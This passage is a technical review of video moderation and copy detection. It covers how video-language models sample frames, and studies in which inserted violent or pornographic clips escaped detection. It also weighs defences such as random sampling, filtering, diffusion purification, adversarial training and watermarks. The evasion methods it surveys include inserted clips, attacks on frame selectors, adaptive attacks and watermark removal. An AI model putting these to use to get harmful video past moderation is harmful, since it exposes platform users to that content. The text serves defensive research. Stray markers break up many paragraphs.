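The number of frames times the number of tokens per frame, plus the length of the question, cannot exceed a video-language model's input limit. If the encoder produces a 14 × 14 grid of tokens for each frame, 196 in all, and the limit is 8,192, as it was for an early version of GPT-4, 41 frames fill almost the whole input. Many models therefore merge each block of four neighbouring tokens into one. This reduces each frame to 49 tokens and makes room for about 160 frames, but it blurs small details. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but every token still requires computation, so developers continue to limit both the number of frames and the detail in each.

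Many models from 2024 took 8, 16 or 32 frames from a video of any length, and some newer ones take more. In tests for *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash received about one frame a second and the open model Qwen3-VL received two. Frames can still be far apart in long videos. The videos in *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a test of long-video understanding, average 109 minutes, so even 256 frames would be about 26 seconds apart.

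### Which platforms use them

TikTok has published the most detail. *Filter-And-Refine*, a paper by its engineers, describes a cascade in which a large model examines only the videos that a small one flags. In online evaluations, the system increased the volume of automatic moderation by 41%, using 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video. TikTok wrote in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* that it was "piloting the use of large language models" in moderation, a phrase that could cover models for text as well as video.

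Meta had recently started testing enforcement tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, once the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods. It named repetitive reviews of graphic content as one suitable task.

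YouTube says that "AI classifiers" flag material for people to review, but doesn't specify what kind of model it uses. Google, YouTube's owner, uses Gemini to enforce its advertising rules, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*, but that concerns advertisements, not uploaded videos. Among these statements, only TikTok's clearly describes a video-language model being used on users' uploads. UNIVID, the moderation system built around written descriptions of videos, is another example from industry.

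Outside researchers use these models too. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a study of what TikTok shows to users of different ages and countries, tested four models as judges of harmful content. In one condition, each model received the caption, a transcript and eight evenly spaced frames.

### Clips that five open models missed

Cao and colleagues added clearly visible clips of violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos from a public collection. In some videos, the clip replaced four seconds at a random point. In others, it appeared in a small corner window throughout, or as a transparent layer over the whole picture.

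The paper describes a danger to people who rely on AI summaries, but the researchers tested five open models with more direct questions, such as "Does this video contain violence?", and counted a "no" as an omission. The table shows the average omission rate across the five models.

| How the clip appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of four seconds of the video | 99% | 91% | 100% |
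| In a corner window, in every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| As a transparent layer, in every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

The researchers did not query the models to adjust the videos, so the failures do not depend on noise calculated for a particular model. However, each category had only ten harmful clips, which the researchers reused across the 200 videos, and a different ten might have been easier or harder to spot.

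The model sometimes answered "yes" without having recognised the clip. When Cao and colleagues asked for the time, position and content of the harmful scene, the answers were often wrong. One video, less than two minutes long, contained a clip of a theft at 0:51, but the model placed the crime at minute 59 and described a woman with long blonde hair in a hospital. The verdict was right, but the details would not have helped a moderator find the scene.

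### Why the models missed them

Cao and colleagues give three causes: sparse sampling, loss of detail, and weak use of what the encoder sees.

Sparse sampling cannot explain the whole result. If a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, a 4-second clip falls between them about half the time, but the models missed far more than half of the replaced segments. ShareGPT4Video, one of the five models, selects key frames instead of sampling evenly, and it still missed 98% of the replaced segments.

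Frame counts in a later paper by the same team support this. Cao and colleagues sampled 32 evenly spaced frames from each of 48 videos containing a 4-second harmful clip and found an average of 0.92 harmful frames per video. Most of the videos therefore probably supplied one harmful frame, yet replacing a segment succeeds about 90% of the time against models that sample evenly.

One frame in 32 is about 3% of the model's visual input. To judge whether a video contains violence, a model should use something like the highest-score rule, under which a single violent frame is enough. The models' answers looked more like the result of averaging across frames.

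Loss of detail matters most for the corner window, because it covers only a few tokens and merging mixes them with their harmless neighbours. Three of the five models belong to the LLaVA family, which preserves more spatial detail, and these did better at spotting pornography in the corner. One of them missed 41% of those clips, while both models outside the family missed all of them.

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested this cause directly on five open models, four of which were also in the first study. They used videos that had already fooled the models, with the harmful clip visible in every frame, and applied one of two filters designed to remove adversarial noise. With the filters alone, the models detected 4.8% of the clips they had previously missed. When the researchers also switched off token merging,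 the models detected 11.0%.

The gain varied by model and category. VideoLLaMA3 improved by 28 percentage points on pornography but got 4 points worse on violence, and two other models hardly changed. These models were trained on merged tokens, so the test may understate how much a model trained without merging would detect. Even so, nearly nine in ten of the clips still escaped detection, so other causes account for a large part of the failure.

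Zhu and colleagues also found that the ten highest detection rates in their main results were all for pornography. A single frame is usually enough to identify pornography, but a model may need several consecutive frames to tell an assault from rough play. Sampled frames can be seconds apart, so they contain little information about movement.

To examine the third cause, the 2025 study compared a full model, LLaVA-Video-7B, with its visual encoder, SigLIP, on 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos per category. The researchers tested the encoder with a probe, a small classifier that works directly on the encoder's output. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the encoder was considerably more accurate on harmful ones. The encoder's output thus contained the information needed to identify harmful videos, but the full model failed to use it.

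This comparison favours the encoder in one respect, because a probe learns to separate exactly the categories in the test, while the full model has to answer a general question in words. A model that nearly always answers "no" would also do well on harmless videos, as the full model did. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that does not use the visual evidence from one that detects it but is biased against reporting harm, though either would cause a platform to miss harmful videos.

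The same researchers then tried selectors that choose frames by their relevance to the question. Under the strictest selector, replacing a segment succeeded only 17% of the time. In PoisonVID, they attacked the selector itself, and the models again missed most of the clips.

### What frontier models see

The five models in the 2025 test came out in 2024. The largest has 32 billion parameters because bigger models did not fit on the researchers' two graphics cards. Newer small models show the same weakness. In the PoisonVID tests, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B missed 93% to 97% of the inserted clips when given 32 evenly spaced frames, although those clips also carried faint noise.

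A brief literature search found no published test of inserted clips on the leading commercial models, but results on other tasks give some idea of what to expect.

Commercial models recognise visible harm well when it is the subject of the video. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,379 harmful videos, using 12 frames and a transcript for each. The models answered three multiple-choice questions per video, one about something openly visible or audible, one about the clip's message, and one about a meaning that depends on outside knowledge, such as a gesture that is hateful only in one culture.

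| | Visible or audible evidence | Message of the clip | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |
| Trained human annotators | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do as moderators. Every video in the collection is harmful, nobody had tried to hide the harm, and the answer options indicate what to look for. A model used for moderation mostly sees harmless videos and has to decide whether a video is harmful at all.

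Very short events are much harder for the models. On the questions in *Moment-Video* (2026), which concern events that last only a moment, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% at one frame a second and 38.3% at five. Raising the rate to 8 or 16 brought no further gain. Two reviewers then checked 300 questions and found that, at eight frames a second, the frames given to each open model contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of them. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. Many of the questions are about the direction or number of movements, so they are harder than asking whether a video contains violence. The results still confirm that a model can receive the decisive frames and give the wrong answer.

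Denser sampling removes part of the problem for short uploads, because sampling one frame per second always captures a few frames of a 4-second clip. No one has tested whether a frontier model would report those few frames. In a long video sampled once every 26 seconds, there is still only about a 15% chance of capturing any frame of a 4-second clip.

### Checking a video against a policy

How much a model reports also depends on the prompt. In the PoisonVID tests, models often omitted more when asked for a summary than when asked directly about harm. A platform would supply more than a one-line question, including its rules and a definition of each banned category.

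Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a policy in *Distributed Implicit Harm*. They generated more than 9,000 short videos, some harmful and some harmless. In the harmful ones, each scene or soundtrack is harmless by itself but the combination is harmful, as when two consecutive scenes imply a racist comparison. When the harm was spread over several scenes, 96% of volunteers who watched the whole videos called them harmful, while volunteers who saw the scenes separately did so 2.5% of the time.

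The models first received a general moderation question and then the same task with the policy. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers and accepted a verdict only if the reasoning was also correct. The table shows how many harmful videos each model detected when the harm was spread over several scenes.

| Model | General question | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
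| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 13.9% | 31.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The policy more than doubled the detection rate for Gemini and the open model MiniCPM-V but made little difference to GPT-5.4. On 128 real videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, Gemini gained much less, rising from 33% to 35%, while GPT-5.4 rose from 12.5% to 19%, a larger gain than on the generated videos. Giving Gemini and two older models 64 frames instead of 8 changed their accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

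These videos test a model's ability to combine innocent parts, which is a different task from spotting four seconds of obvious violence, so low scores here do not mean that Gemini would miss an inserted clip. But the results show that a one-line question can seriously underestimate what a model can detect, and the 2025 study used only such questions.

The commercial models in the table wrongly flagged no more than 3% of the harmless videos with either prompt. Like the older open models, they rarely flagged anything. Because they answer "yes" or "no" in text, the operator also cannot lower a threshold to catch more harmful videos. TikTok's engineers avoided this limitation by turning their large model into a classifier, which took only a small amount of labelled data. Omission rates for models that answer in words may therefore be a poor guide to TikTok's system.

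Training improves detection much more than prompting does. Wang and colleagues trained five versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on their own videos and on written explanations of why each one was harmful. Detection improved by more than 60 percentage points for the strongest versions, without more false alarms. The same process generated the training and test videos, which makes such a gain easier to achieve, but detection of the real videos also rose sharply.

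Developers train purpose-built guard models on examples of banned material and likewise supply the policy with each video. *BLM-Guard* (2026) describes one for short video advertisements that looks for exaggerated claims and for mismatches, such as between pictures and words. The model did better than earlier systems and also worked on policies outside its training data.

The literature search found no published test of inserted clips on guard models either, but the number of frames they use gives some indication of the risk. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a guard model that examines between 2 and 20 frames per video, at most one a second. That covers a 20-second video fairly closely, but in a two-minute video even 20 frames would be about six seconds apart. A 4-second clip would fall between two of them about a third of the time, however well the model had learned the policy.

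## Experiments on defences

Each defence covers only some attacks. Examining more frames, for example, would help against short harmful clips but not against noise spread over a whole video. A defence's measured strength also depends on how hard researchers tried to break it. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods of cleaning videos before classification did far worse under adaptive attacks, which researchers design with knowledge of the defence.

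### Picking frames at random

The insertion attack on Google's labelling service worked because the service always labelled the first frame of each second. Hosseini and colleagues proposed still sampling one frame a second but choosing it at random. They could not change Google's code, so they simulated this defence by inserting their picture at random positions while the service kept sampling at fixed ones. In both cases, the chance that a sampled frame is the attacker's equals the share of frames the attacker has replaced.

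Hosseini and colleagues replaced two random frames in every second, or 8% of a video at 25 frames a second. The API returned mostly the original labels and none for the inserted picture. Pictures placed in the sampled positions had determined the top label while making up only 2% of the video. They do not say how many videos they tried, and they did not know how the service pooled its frames. A filter that acts on the highest frame score would still react to the few inserted frames that random sampling selects.

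Random sampling needs no extra computation. Its main drawback is that the same upload can get a different result each time, which makes appeals harder to settle. An operator could avoid this by calculating the frame positions from the file and a secret key, so that the same file always gives the same frames.

Random frame sampling does nothing against a perturbation of every frame, because whichever frames the system picks will contain the noise. The flicker pattern that Pony and colleagues calculated for I3D, for instance, usually worked even when it was not aligned with the start of the clip. Random sampling does force the attacker to alter much more of the video. Hosseini and colleagues explain that adding unrelated noise to successive frames makes the video hard to compress, so the codec lowers the quality of every frame to keep the file small, and viewers find the result very disturbing.

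### Picking frames by how much the picture changes

Fojcik and Syga looked for a better way to choose frames for copy detection than taking one every second. Their software calculates the average pixel difference between each frame and the next, which gives a curve with peaks at cuts and sudden movements. It smooths the curve with a moving average over 30, 50 or 100 frames. One version of the method takes the frames at the peaks, and another takes those midway between peaks.

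Both versions were tested on 1,681 videos from the 2023 contest, using the contest winner's system with only the choice of frames changed. One test blacked out random frames, and another blacked out the middle frame of every second. The scores in the table are micro-average precision, and the last two columns give speed and storage.

| Frames chosen | No blackouts | 1 frame in 25 blacked out at random | Middle frame of each second blacked out | Videos processed per second | Storage compared with the winner |
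|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a second (contest winner) | 93.4% | 87.9% | 37.1% | 1.58 | 100% |
| At the peaks, 30-frame average | 93.0% | 80.9% | 37.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Between peaks, 30-frame average | 93.0% | 88.1% | 88.4% | 2.39 | 71% |
| Between peaks, 50-frame average | 92.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 3.27 | 44% |

The 50-frame average doubled the system's speed, cut storage by more than half, and lowered precision on videos without blackouts by less than one point. With the 100-frame average, precision fell to 83.4% because heavy smoothing removes the peaks that mark short scenes.

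The targeted blackouts reduced the winner's score by 56 points but the midpoint version's by only about five. A black frame differs sharply from both its neighbours and creates a peak, so the peak version tends to pick the black frames, while the midpoint version avoids them. The paper gives the same score, 0.3705, for the winner and the peak version under this attack. Two different methods are unlikely to agree to four digits, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

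These blackouts were an adaptive attack on the winner, because they hit the frames it samples, but not on the midpoint version. Someone who knew the midpoint rule could try to move the peaks by smoothing real cuts or brightening single frames, as Hosseini and colleagues did to hide and invent cuts in Google's service. Both changes would also affect Fojcik and Syga's curve, although Hosseini and colleagues' own detector compared counts of grey shades rather than pixels.

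Moving the peaks would make the system take frames from different moments than it took from the original. The frames would probably still match in a slow scene, where they would look much the same, but might not in a fast one. Fojcik and Syga did not test this. They say only that the midpoint version "may offer better resistance" to inserted frames than the peak version, which they call vulnerable.

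They also report that the new method's score did not change when videos played at half speed or up to 1.5 times as fast, whereas the winner's fell to 87.1% at the highest speed. The test kept every frame and changed only how long each one stayed on screen. The new rule counts frames, not seconds, so it picked the same ones at every speed. A platform that converts uploads to a standard frame rate would drop or repeat some frames, so the selected frames would no longer match exactly.

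### Looking for frames that do not belong

A system can also search for inserted frames directly. An inserted picture causes two sharp changes in a row, with similar frames on either side, whereas a normal cut causes one lasting change. In 2017, Google's service already reported a cut wherever the car appeared in the video of a building, yet it still gave the video labels for the car. An operator could manually check videos with this pattern, although music videos and flashing lights would cause some false alarms. A faint copy of a picture blended into an existing frame would be harder to find, because a weaker blend causes a smaller change.

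AdvIT (2019) applied a similar idea to noise that viewers cannot see. It uses motion to predict a frame from the ones before it, then compares the model's outputs for the predicted and real frames. The outputs are similar for natural frames but usually differ for attacked ones, because adversarial noise depends on exact pixel values that the prediction does not reproduce.

Newer work looks for attacks in groups of inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, keep a set of clean examples and compare each batch of incoming ones with it. Their method uses the features that the classifier computes just before it assigns a label, and measures two things. The first is how widely the features spread. For a set of examples x, the spread is

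V = average of k(x, x) − average of k(x, x′)

where k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical features, and x′ is another example from the same set. If two clean examples have an average similarity of 0.7, V is 0.3. If attacked examples have an average similarity of 0.5, V is 0.5, and the difference counts as evidence of an attack. The second measurement is how the features respond when the software adds a little random noise to each input. Attacked examples tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, so their features should be less stable.

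To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, the software mixes the clean and incoming examples, splits them at random many times, and measures the difference for each split. It raises an alarm only if the original difference is larger than nearly all of these. The operator sets the false alarm rate for clean batches, for example 5%.

An earlier test that compared only the average position of the features caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, but 59% of batches of 20. USAD caught nearly all attacked batches of ten images when the attack could change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. Most of these experiments used still images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

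A batch alarm does not identify which upload is attacked. A platform that received a million clean uploads a day and tested them in batches of 100 would have 500 false alarms at the 5% setting, involving 50,000 uploads. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test also reacts to any change in the mix of uploads. A major sports event could set it off. Treating the frames of one video as the batch would have the same problem, because 60 frames of one football match are much more alike than the items in a varied reference set. The method therefore suits monitoring for a wave of attacks better than deciding what to do with a single video.

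### Filtering the input

A platform can process every video before classification in the hope of destroying adversarial noise. Plinskiy and colleagues tested several simple filters in their benchmark and averaged the results over the classifiers it compared. The table shows robust accuracy under three of their seven attacks. I-FGSM changes pixels in small steps in the direction that increases the model's error. Korhonen is named after its author. ST-Adv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

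| Filter | Clean accuracy (calculated) | I-FGSM | Korhonen | ST-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| Cropping and resizing | 74% | 9.2% | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Flipping | 74% | 5.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% |
| Blurring | 68% | 5.2% | 34.7% | 61.8% |
| Rotation | 69% | 14.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Shuffling frames | 74% | 5.3% | 24.9% | 67.2% |
| Temporal median | 70% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% |

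The published results do not include accuracy on clean videos after filtering, so the column above estimates it by dividing robust accuracy by one minus the attack success rate. The estimates from the three attacks agree to within about two points. Rotation, blurring and the temporal median each lower accuracy on clean videos by roughly four to six points, and the other filters lower it by almost nothing.

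None of the filters gives useful protection against I-FGSM. Rotation works best, but it still leaves 86% of videos with a wrong label. Against the weak ST-Adv attack, rotation loses more accuracy on ordinary footage than it recovers on attacked footage. Shuffling the frames barely helps against I-FGSM, although the 2021 paper that introduced it as a defence found that noise was sensitive to frame order.

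Cropping and rotation look much better against the Korhonen attack, raising accuracy from 9.2% to 56% or more. The gain is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack took the filter into account. In a non-adaptive test, the benchmark calculates noise against the unprotected classifier f and applies the filter P only at the end. The noise fits pixels in their original positions, so a small rotation can spoil it. An adaptive attacker treats the filter and the classifier as one model,

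F(x) = f(P(x))

and calculates noise that will have its effect after the rotation. Plinskiy and colleagues say that they give adaptive results for filters that have a usable gradient or approximation, and non-adaptive results for the rest. Their table does not mark which figures are which.

Jiang and colleagues describe two standard techniques for attacking a filter that has no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, has none because it rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the output. In the first technique, the attacker runs the real filter but calculates the gradient as if it had returned the video unchanged, which works because a good filter barely changes the video. In the second, used when the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as the attack in *Adversarial Deepfakes* averages over many kinds of processing.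 The second technique would also apply to random frame sampling when an attacker can alter every frame.

The effect of a temporal median filter depends on the type of attack. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of its values in several neighbouring frames. When noise covers all of those frames, the median is noisy too, and the filter made the models slightly less robust to I-FGSM. If only one frame in three is foreign, each pixel still has two genuine values, which are usually close together, and the median is either one of them or a value in between. The filter should therefore remove most of a single inserted picture, provided that it runs on the full video before sampling. The benchmark has not tested this, because it applies filters after sampling and none of the attacks with published results inserts frames.

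### Rebuilding the video with a diffusion model

VideoPure is a more elaborate filter. It uses ModelScope, a diffusion model for video, which can turn noise into realistic footage. An encoder first converts each frame into a much smaller set of numbers. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and its code has 4,096. The standard method then adds noise to the code in small steps:

z_t = √(1 − β_t) · z_(t−1) + √β_t · noise

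Here z_t is the code after step t, and β_t sets how much noise the step adds. If β were 0.01 at every step, after 100 steps the original signal would keep about 60% of its strength, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. A perturbation of a few grey levels is tiny by comparison. When the diffusion model removes the noise, it should restore the features of real video but not the attacker's changes.

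Adding and removing noise separately for each frame would make the frames inconsistent, so VideoPure predicts the noise from the first frame and carries it through the others. While removing the noise, it adjusts each intermediate version to keep the structure of the original video. The classifier then labels all the intermediate versions, and VideoPure uses the most common label. An operator does not need to retrain the classifier.

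Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure against attackers who knew nothing about the system, only the classifier, or both the classifier and the defence. The last group used both techniques described above and an attack designed for diffusion-based filters. The paper reports that VideoPure did better overall than other filters.

A brief literature search found no independent test of VideoPure. VCR-Bench includes it among its ten defences, but the published results have no figures for it. Independent tests matter because part of the method aims to make the attacker's search harder. The developers say that the vote traps the search in a solution that fools only some of the versions. A better search method can remove such an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues note that a diffusion-based method for detecting attacked images had this problem, since adaptive attacks built for diffusion models could defeat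 it.

Running a video diffusion model on every upload would also be expensive, and the classifier has to label several versions of each clip. A platform that cannot afford to run a large video-language model on every upload would be unlikely to purify every upload. The method would probably leave an inserted photograph of a car in place, because the photograph is ordinary video content rather than noise.

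### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each step, the training program attacks the current version of the model and then adjusts the model to give the correct label for the attacked video. In mathematical form, it looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over x′ of loss(x′) ]

where x′ is any altered version of the video within the permitted limit. Jiang and colleagues list three costs. The model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary videos, it may stay vulnerable to kinds of attack that it did not see in training, and generating attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation. The last problem is worse for video than for still pictures.

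OUDefend (2021) and AAT (2022) tried to improve on this approach. OUDefend added a network that restores attacked videos, and AAT used a curriculum to vary the attacks as training progressed. Wang and colleagues, who attacked the router of mixture-of-experts video models, later compared their own defence with both.

Their strongest attack targets the router and the rest of the model at the same time, so that the router sends the video to a weak expert and the noise also misleads that expert. The defence reverses this in three stages. Each round of training first strengthens the router, then the experts that an attack would exploit, and finally the whole model. It also penalises the ratio

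(change in the model's output)² / (change in the video)²

A low ratio means that a small change to the input cannot change the output much. The researchers tested the method on UCF-101 with small networks as experts. The attacks in the table could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. PGD is a standard attack that changes the input in repeated small steps, and AutoAttack combines four attacks.

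| Training method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack on router and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| OUDefend | 51.7% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| AAT | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| New method, whole model only | 51.7% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 9.8% |
| New method, all three stages | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Only the full method resisted the joint attack. Training the whole model without the separate stages looked like a large improvement under PGD (30% against 19%), but under AutoAttack the advantage was about one point. Testing with only one kind of attack can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, but two of the models did better against it, so the version used in these tests was probably not at full strength.

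The full method trained separately on attacks against the router, the experts and the whole model. The joint attack targets both the router and the whole model, which probably favours the method in the last column. The tests did not cover inserted frames, closing cards or restyled videos, and adversarial training may not carry over to these kinds of change.

Even the best model mislabelled nearly half of the ordinary clips. Wang and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the same network without adversarial training, so the loss in accuracy from that training is unknown. The low scores may also be partly due to the small size of the networks. The defence changes only the training, so labelling a video takes no extra computation. The new model needed about 62% less computation per clip than a comparable one that runs all its experts every time, and the OUDefend version needed about eleven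 times as much as the new model.

In copy detection, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested one fingerprint with this kind of training, DINOHash. Its developers adapted the image network DINOv2 on attacked pictures and shortened its output to 96 bits. At a strict threshold, DINOHash found 24% of altered pictures, compared with 61% for the smallest DINOv2 network without that training. DINOHash's shorter code probably explains a large part of the gap, since a 256-bit code from the same DINOv2 network found 52%.

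White-box attacks evaded that 256-bit code for every picture at a limit of 2 grey levels, even though the code used a secret key. The key scrambles the network's output, but the noise changes the output before the scrambling. The key did protect privacy, because software trained under a different key could not reconstruct the pictures from the codes.

### Watermarks alongside fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden signal that a rights holder adds to a work before releasing it. Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked their registered works and put the copies through the same edits that they used for fingerprints. For video they used Video Seal, an open system that hides a 256-bit key in the picture.

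To check a copy, the software reads 256 bits from the video and counts how many match the expected key. In an unmarked video, 128 bits match by chance on average. Requiring at least 167 matching bits keeps the chance of a false match with one key below one in a million.

The table shows how many altered copies each method recognised, with one fingerprint for each kind of media.

| Media | Watermark | Fingerprint | Either one |
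|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (TrustMark, DINOv2-S) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Sound (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, TMK+PDQF) | 92% | 64% | 92% |

For images, watermarks and fingerprints failed on different copies, so using both recognised more copies than either alone. For video, fingerprints added almost nothing, apart from recognising a few simulated screen recordings. Video Seal's watermark key remained readable after cropping, flipping, rotation and the insertion of an excerpt into other footage, while many of the fingerprints failed. Both failed when the video was shrunk into a corner of another one.

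The video figures come from two different tasks. The software checked each copy against one expected key, while the fingerprint had to pick the right work out of a collection of 443. A platform does not know which work an upload contains, so it would have to compare the decoded bits with every registered key. At a false-match chance of one in a million per key, ten million registered works could produce about ten false matches for each innocent upload. Raising the requirement to 176 of the 256 bits would lower the chance per key to about one in a billion, and the chance of any false match for an upload to 1% or less. This assumes that the bits read from unmarked video behave like coin tosses. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no evidence against this, but they tested only six unmarked videos. They do not report how many altered copies would pass the stricter requirement.

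Watermarking new releases costs little, since adding PixelSeal, a similar watermark, to an hour of high-definition video took about one dollar's worth of computing time. It does reduce picture quality somewhat. Both video watermarks needed twice their default strength to remain reliable on all six test clips after ordinary compression, and the traces they left in the picture were visibly coarser at that strength when magnified.

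Adding a watermark also changed the ISCC fingerprint of 62% of pictures so much that the marked copy no longer matched the original. Operators who use both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore compute the fingerprint from the marked version they publish.

The main limitation is that a watermark does not help with unmarked copies already in circulation. Someone who records violence for publication also has no reason to mark the footage so that platforms can find it.

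Attackers can also remove watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that adding noise to a picture and then reconstructing it removes invisible watermarks of this type. VideoPure uses a similar process to remove adversarial noise. They also cite research in which small, calculated changes evaded detection with less visible damage than JPEG compression. Their own watermark tests covered only routine processing, so the 92% does not measure how many marks would survive a deliberate attack. They conclude that "neither family is a security boundary".

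### Checking and locating a match

A platform can examine a match more closely before acting on it. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied a geometric check to pictures, comparing local details such as corners and edges with those of the original. Together with a slightly looser threshold, the check reduced false matches for DINOv2-S from 180 to 104 among 26,820 unregistered pictures, and it lowered the share of altered copies found only from 61.2% to 60.4%. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies, whose details do line up with the original.

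This check should be more useful against forced matches. A forger can alter a holiday picture by a few grey levels until its fingerprint matches a film still, but the picture's corners and edges barely move and would not line up with those in the still. The researchers counted forgeries as successful without applying the check, so its effect is unknown. An adaptive attacker could also try to get past the check.

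In video, frame-by-frame matching also shows which part of an upload matches. To measure how precisely it located inserted excerpts, the researchers divided the duration of the overlap between the reported and true passages by the total time the two covered, counting the overlap once. The average was 1.00 for SSCD and 0.98 for DINOv2-S, where 1 is a perfect result.

An operator could cut out the passage and match it again on its own. In the earlier example of an excerpt that filled a third of an upload, the average descriptor scored 0.45 against the original, below the threshold. Without the surrounding footage, the score should rise to nearly 1.

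Averaged SSCD ranked the true original first far more often than frame-by-frame SSCD did, so an operator could first use averages to shortlist candidates, then use frame-by-frame matching to locate the passage, and then use a second average to decide whether the clip matches. Nobody has published a test of this combination. The combination would not withstand white-box noise, which defeated both versions of SSCD on every clip.

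The method also needs an original to compare with. A video classifier has none, so it can't use the method to identify foreign frames. Even a copy detector that samples one frame a second misses a single frame that falls between its samples, though it can find a passage of several seconds.

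## Filters in use: platform records, outside investigations and legal duties

In a laboratory test, researchers know which videos are copies, so they can count the ones a system misses. Nobody knows this for all the videos people upload to a platform, so evidence about filters in use comes mostly from the platforms' own counts and from outsiders who searched for copies or found them by chance.

### What YouTube's figures count

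YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which covers the company's latest transparency report. YouTube's software made 99.76% of the claims automatically, and rights holders made the rest by hand. The 4,454 rights holders that used Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. They chose to earn money from the video instead of blocking it in more than 90% of claims.

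These figures do not show how well Content ID resists evasion. That would take the share of copies it finds:

copies found / (copies found + copies missed)

YouTube's count of claims is only a rough measure of the copies it found, since some claims are wrong, and it leaves out the copies it missed. The 2025 count would be the same whether YouTube missed 10 million copies (finding about 99.6% of the total) or 2.5 billion (finding half). The 14% rise is also hard to interpret, because more copying, more reference files or better matching would each raise the count.

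Manual claims show some of what Content ID misses. YouTube lets many of its Content ID partners search for copies that the software overlooked, and they made about 6.9 million such claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The 2025 percentage implies about 6 million, so either the software missed less or rights holders searched less. YouTube says in its report for the second half of 2023 that Content ID can miss a copy because the uploader tried to evade it or because the video used the work only briefly, but does not say how often each happens. These counts also leave out copies that nobody noticed.

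### Few disputes do not prove few errors

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of those disputes, about 8.7 million. Not all of these were false matches. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file and ended up claiming other people's videos, including NASA's own. The software recognised the footage correctly, but the footage should not have been in the reference collection. In other disputes the match is correct but the uploader has a licence or a legal exception such as fair use. An uploader also wins when the claimant fails to answer within 30 days, even if the claim was valid.

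The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil liberties group, objects to treating the low dispute rate as a sign of accuracy. It was responding to YouTube's first transparency report, which covered the first half of 2021 and also put disputes below 1% of claims. Creators told the EFF that they were afraid to dispute claims because a dispute could lead to a copyright strike, and they could lose their channel after enough strikes. One music reviewer accepts every claim and gives up most or all of the direct income from the videos rather than spend months disputing the claims.

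YouTube says in YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* that a claim is different from a strike and usually does not affect the channel. Both accounts can be right. A claim alone brings no strike, but an uploader who keeps contesting it may face a formal removal request, which can. YouTube's figures for July to December 2023 show where uploaders gave up:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
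| Claims disputed | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 |
| Failed disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including some made without a dispute first | 179,008 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 97,175 |
| Failed appeals that the uploader cancelled, or where the video was deleted | 68,347 |

Only 6% of uploaders who lost a dispute appealed, although 54% of all appeals succeeded. Among failed appeals, 84% ended with a cancelled appeal or a deleted video, and YouTube gives some uploaders seven days to do either and avoid a strike. Fear of a strike could explain this pattern, but so could uploaders dropping weak cases. Those who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so their success rate cannot be applied to the 99.6% of claims that nobody contested.

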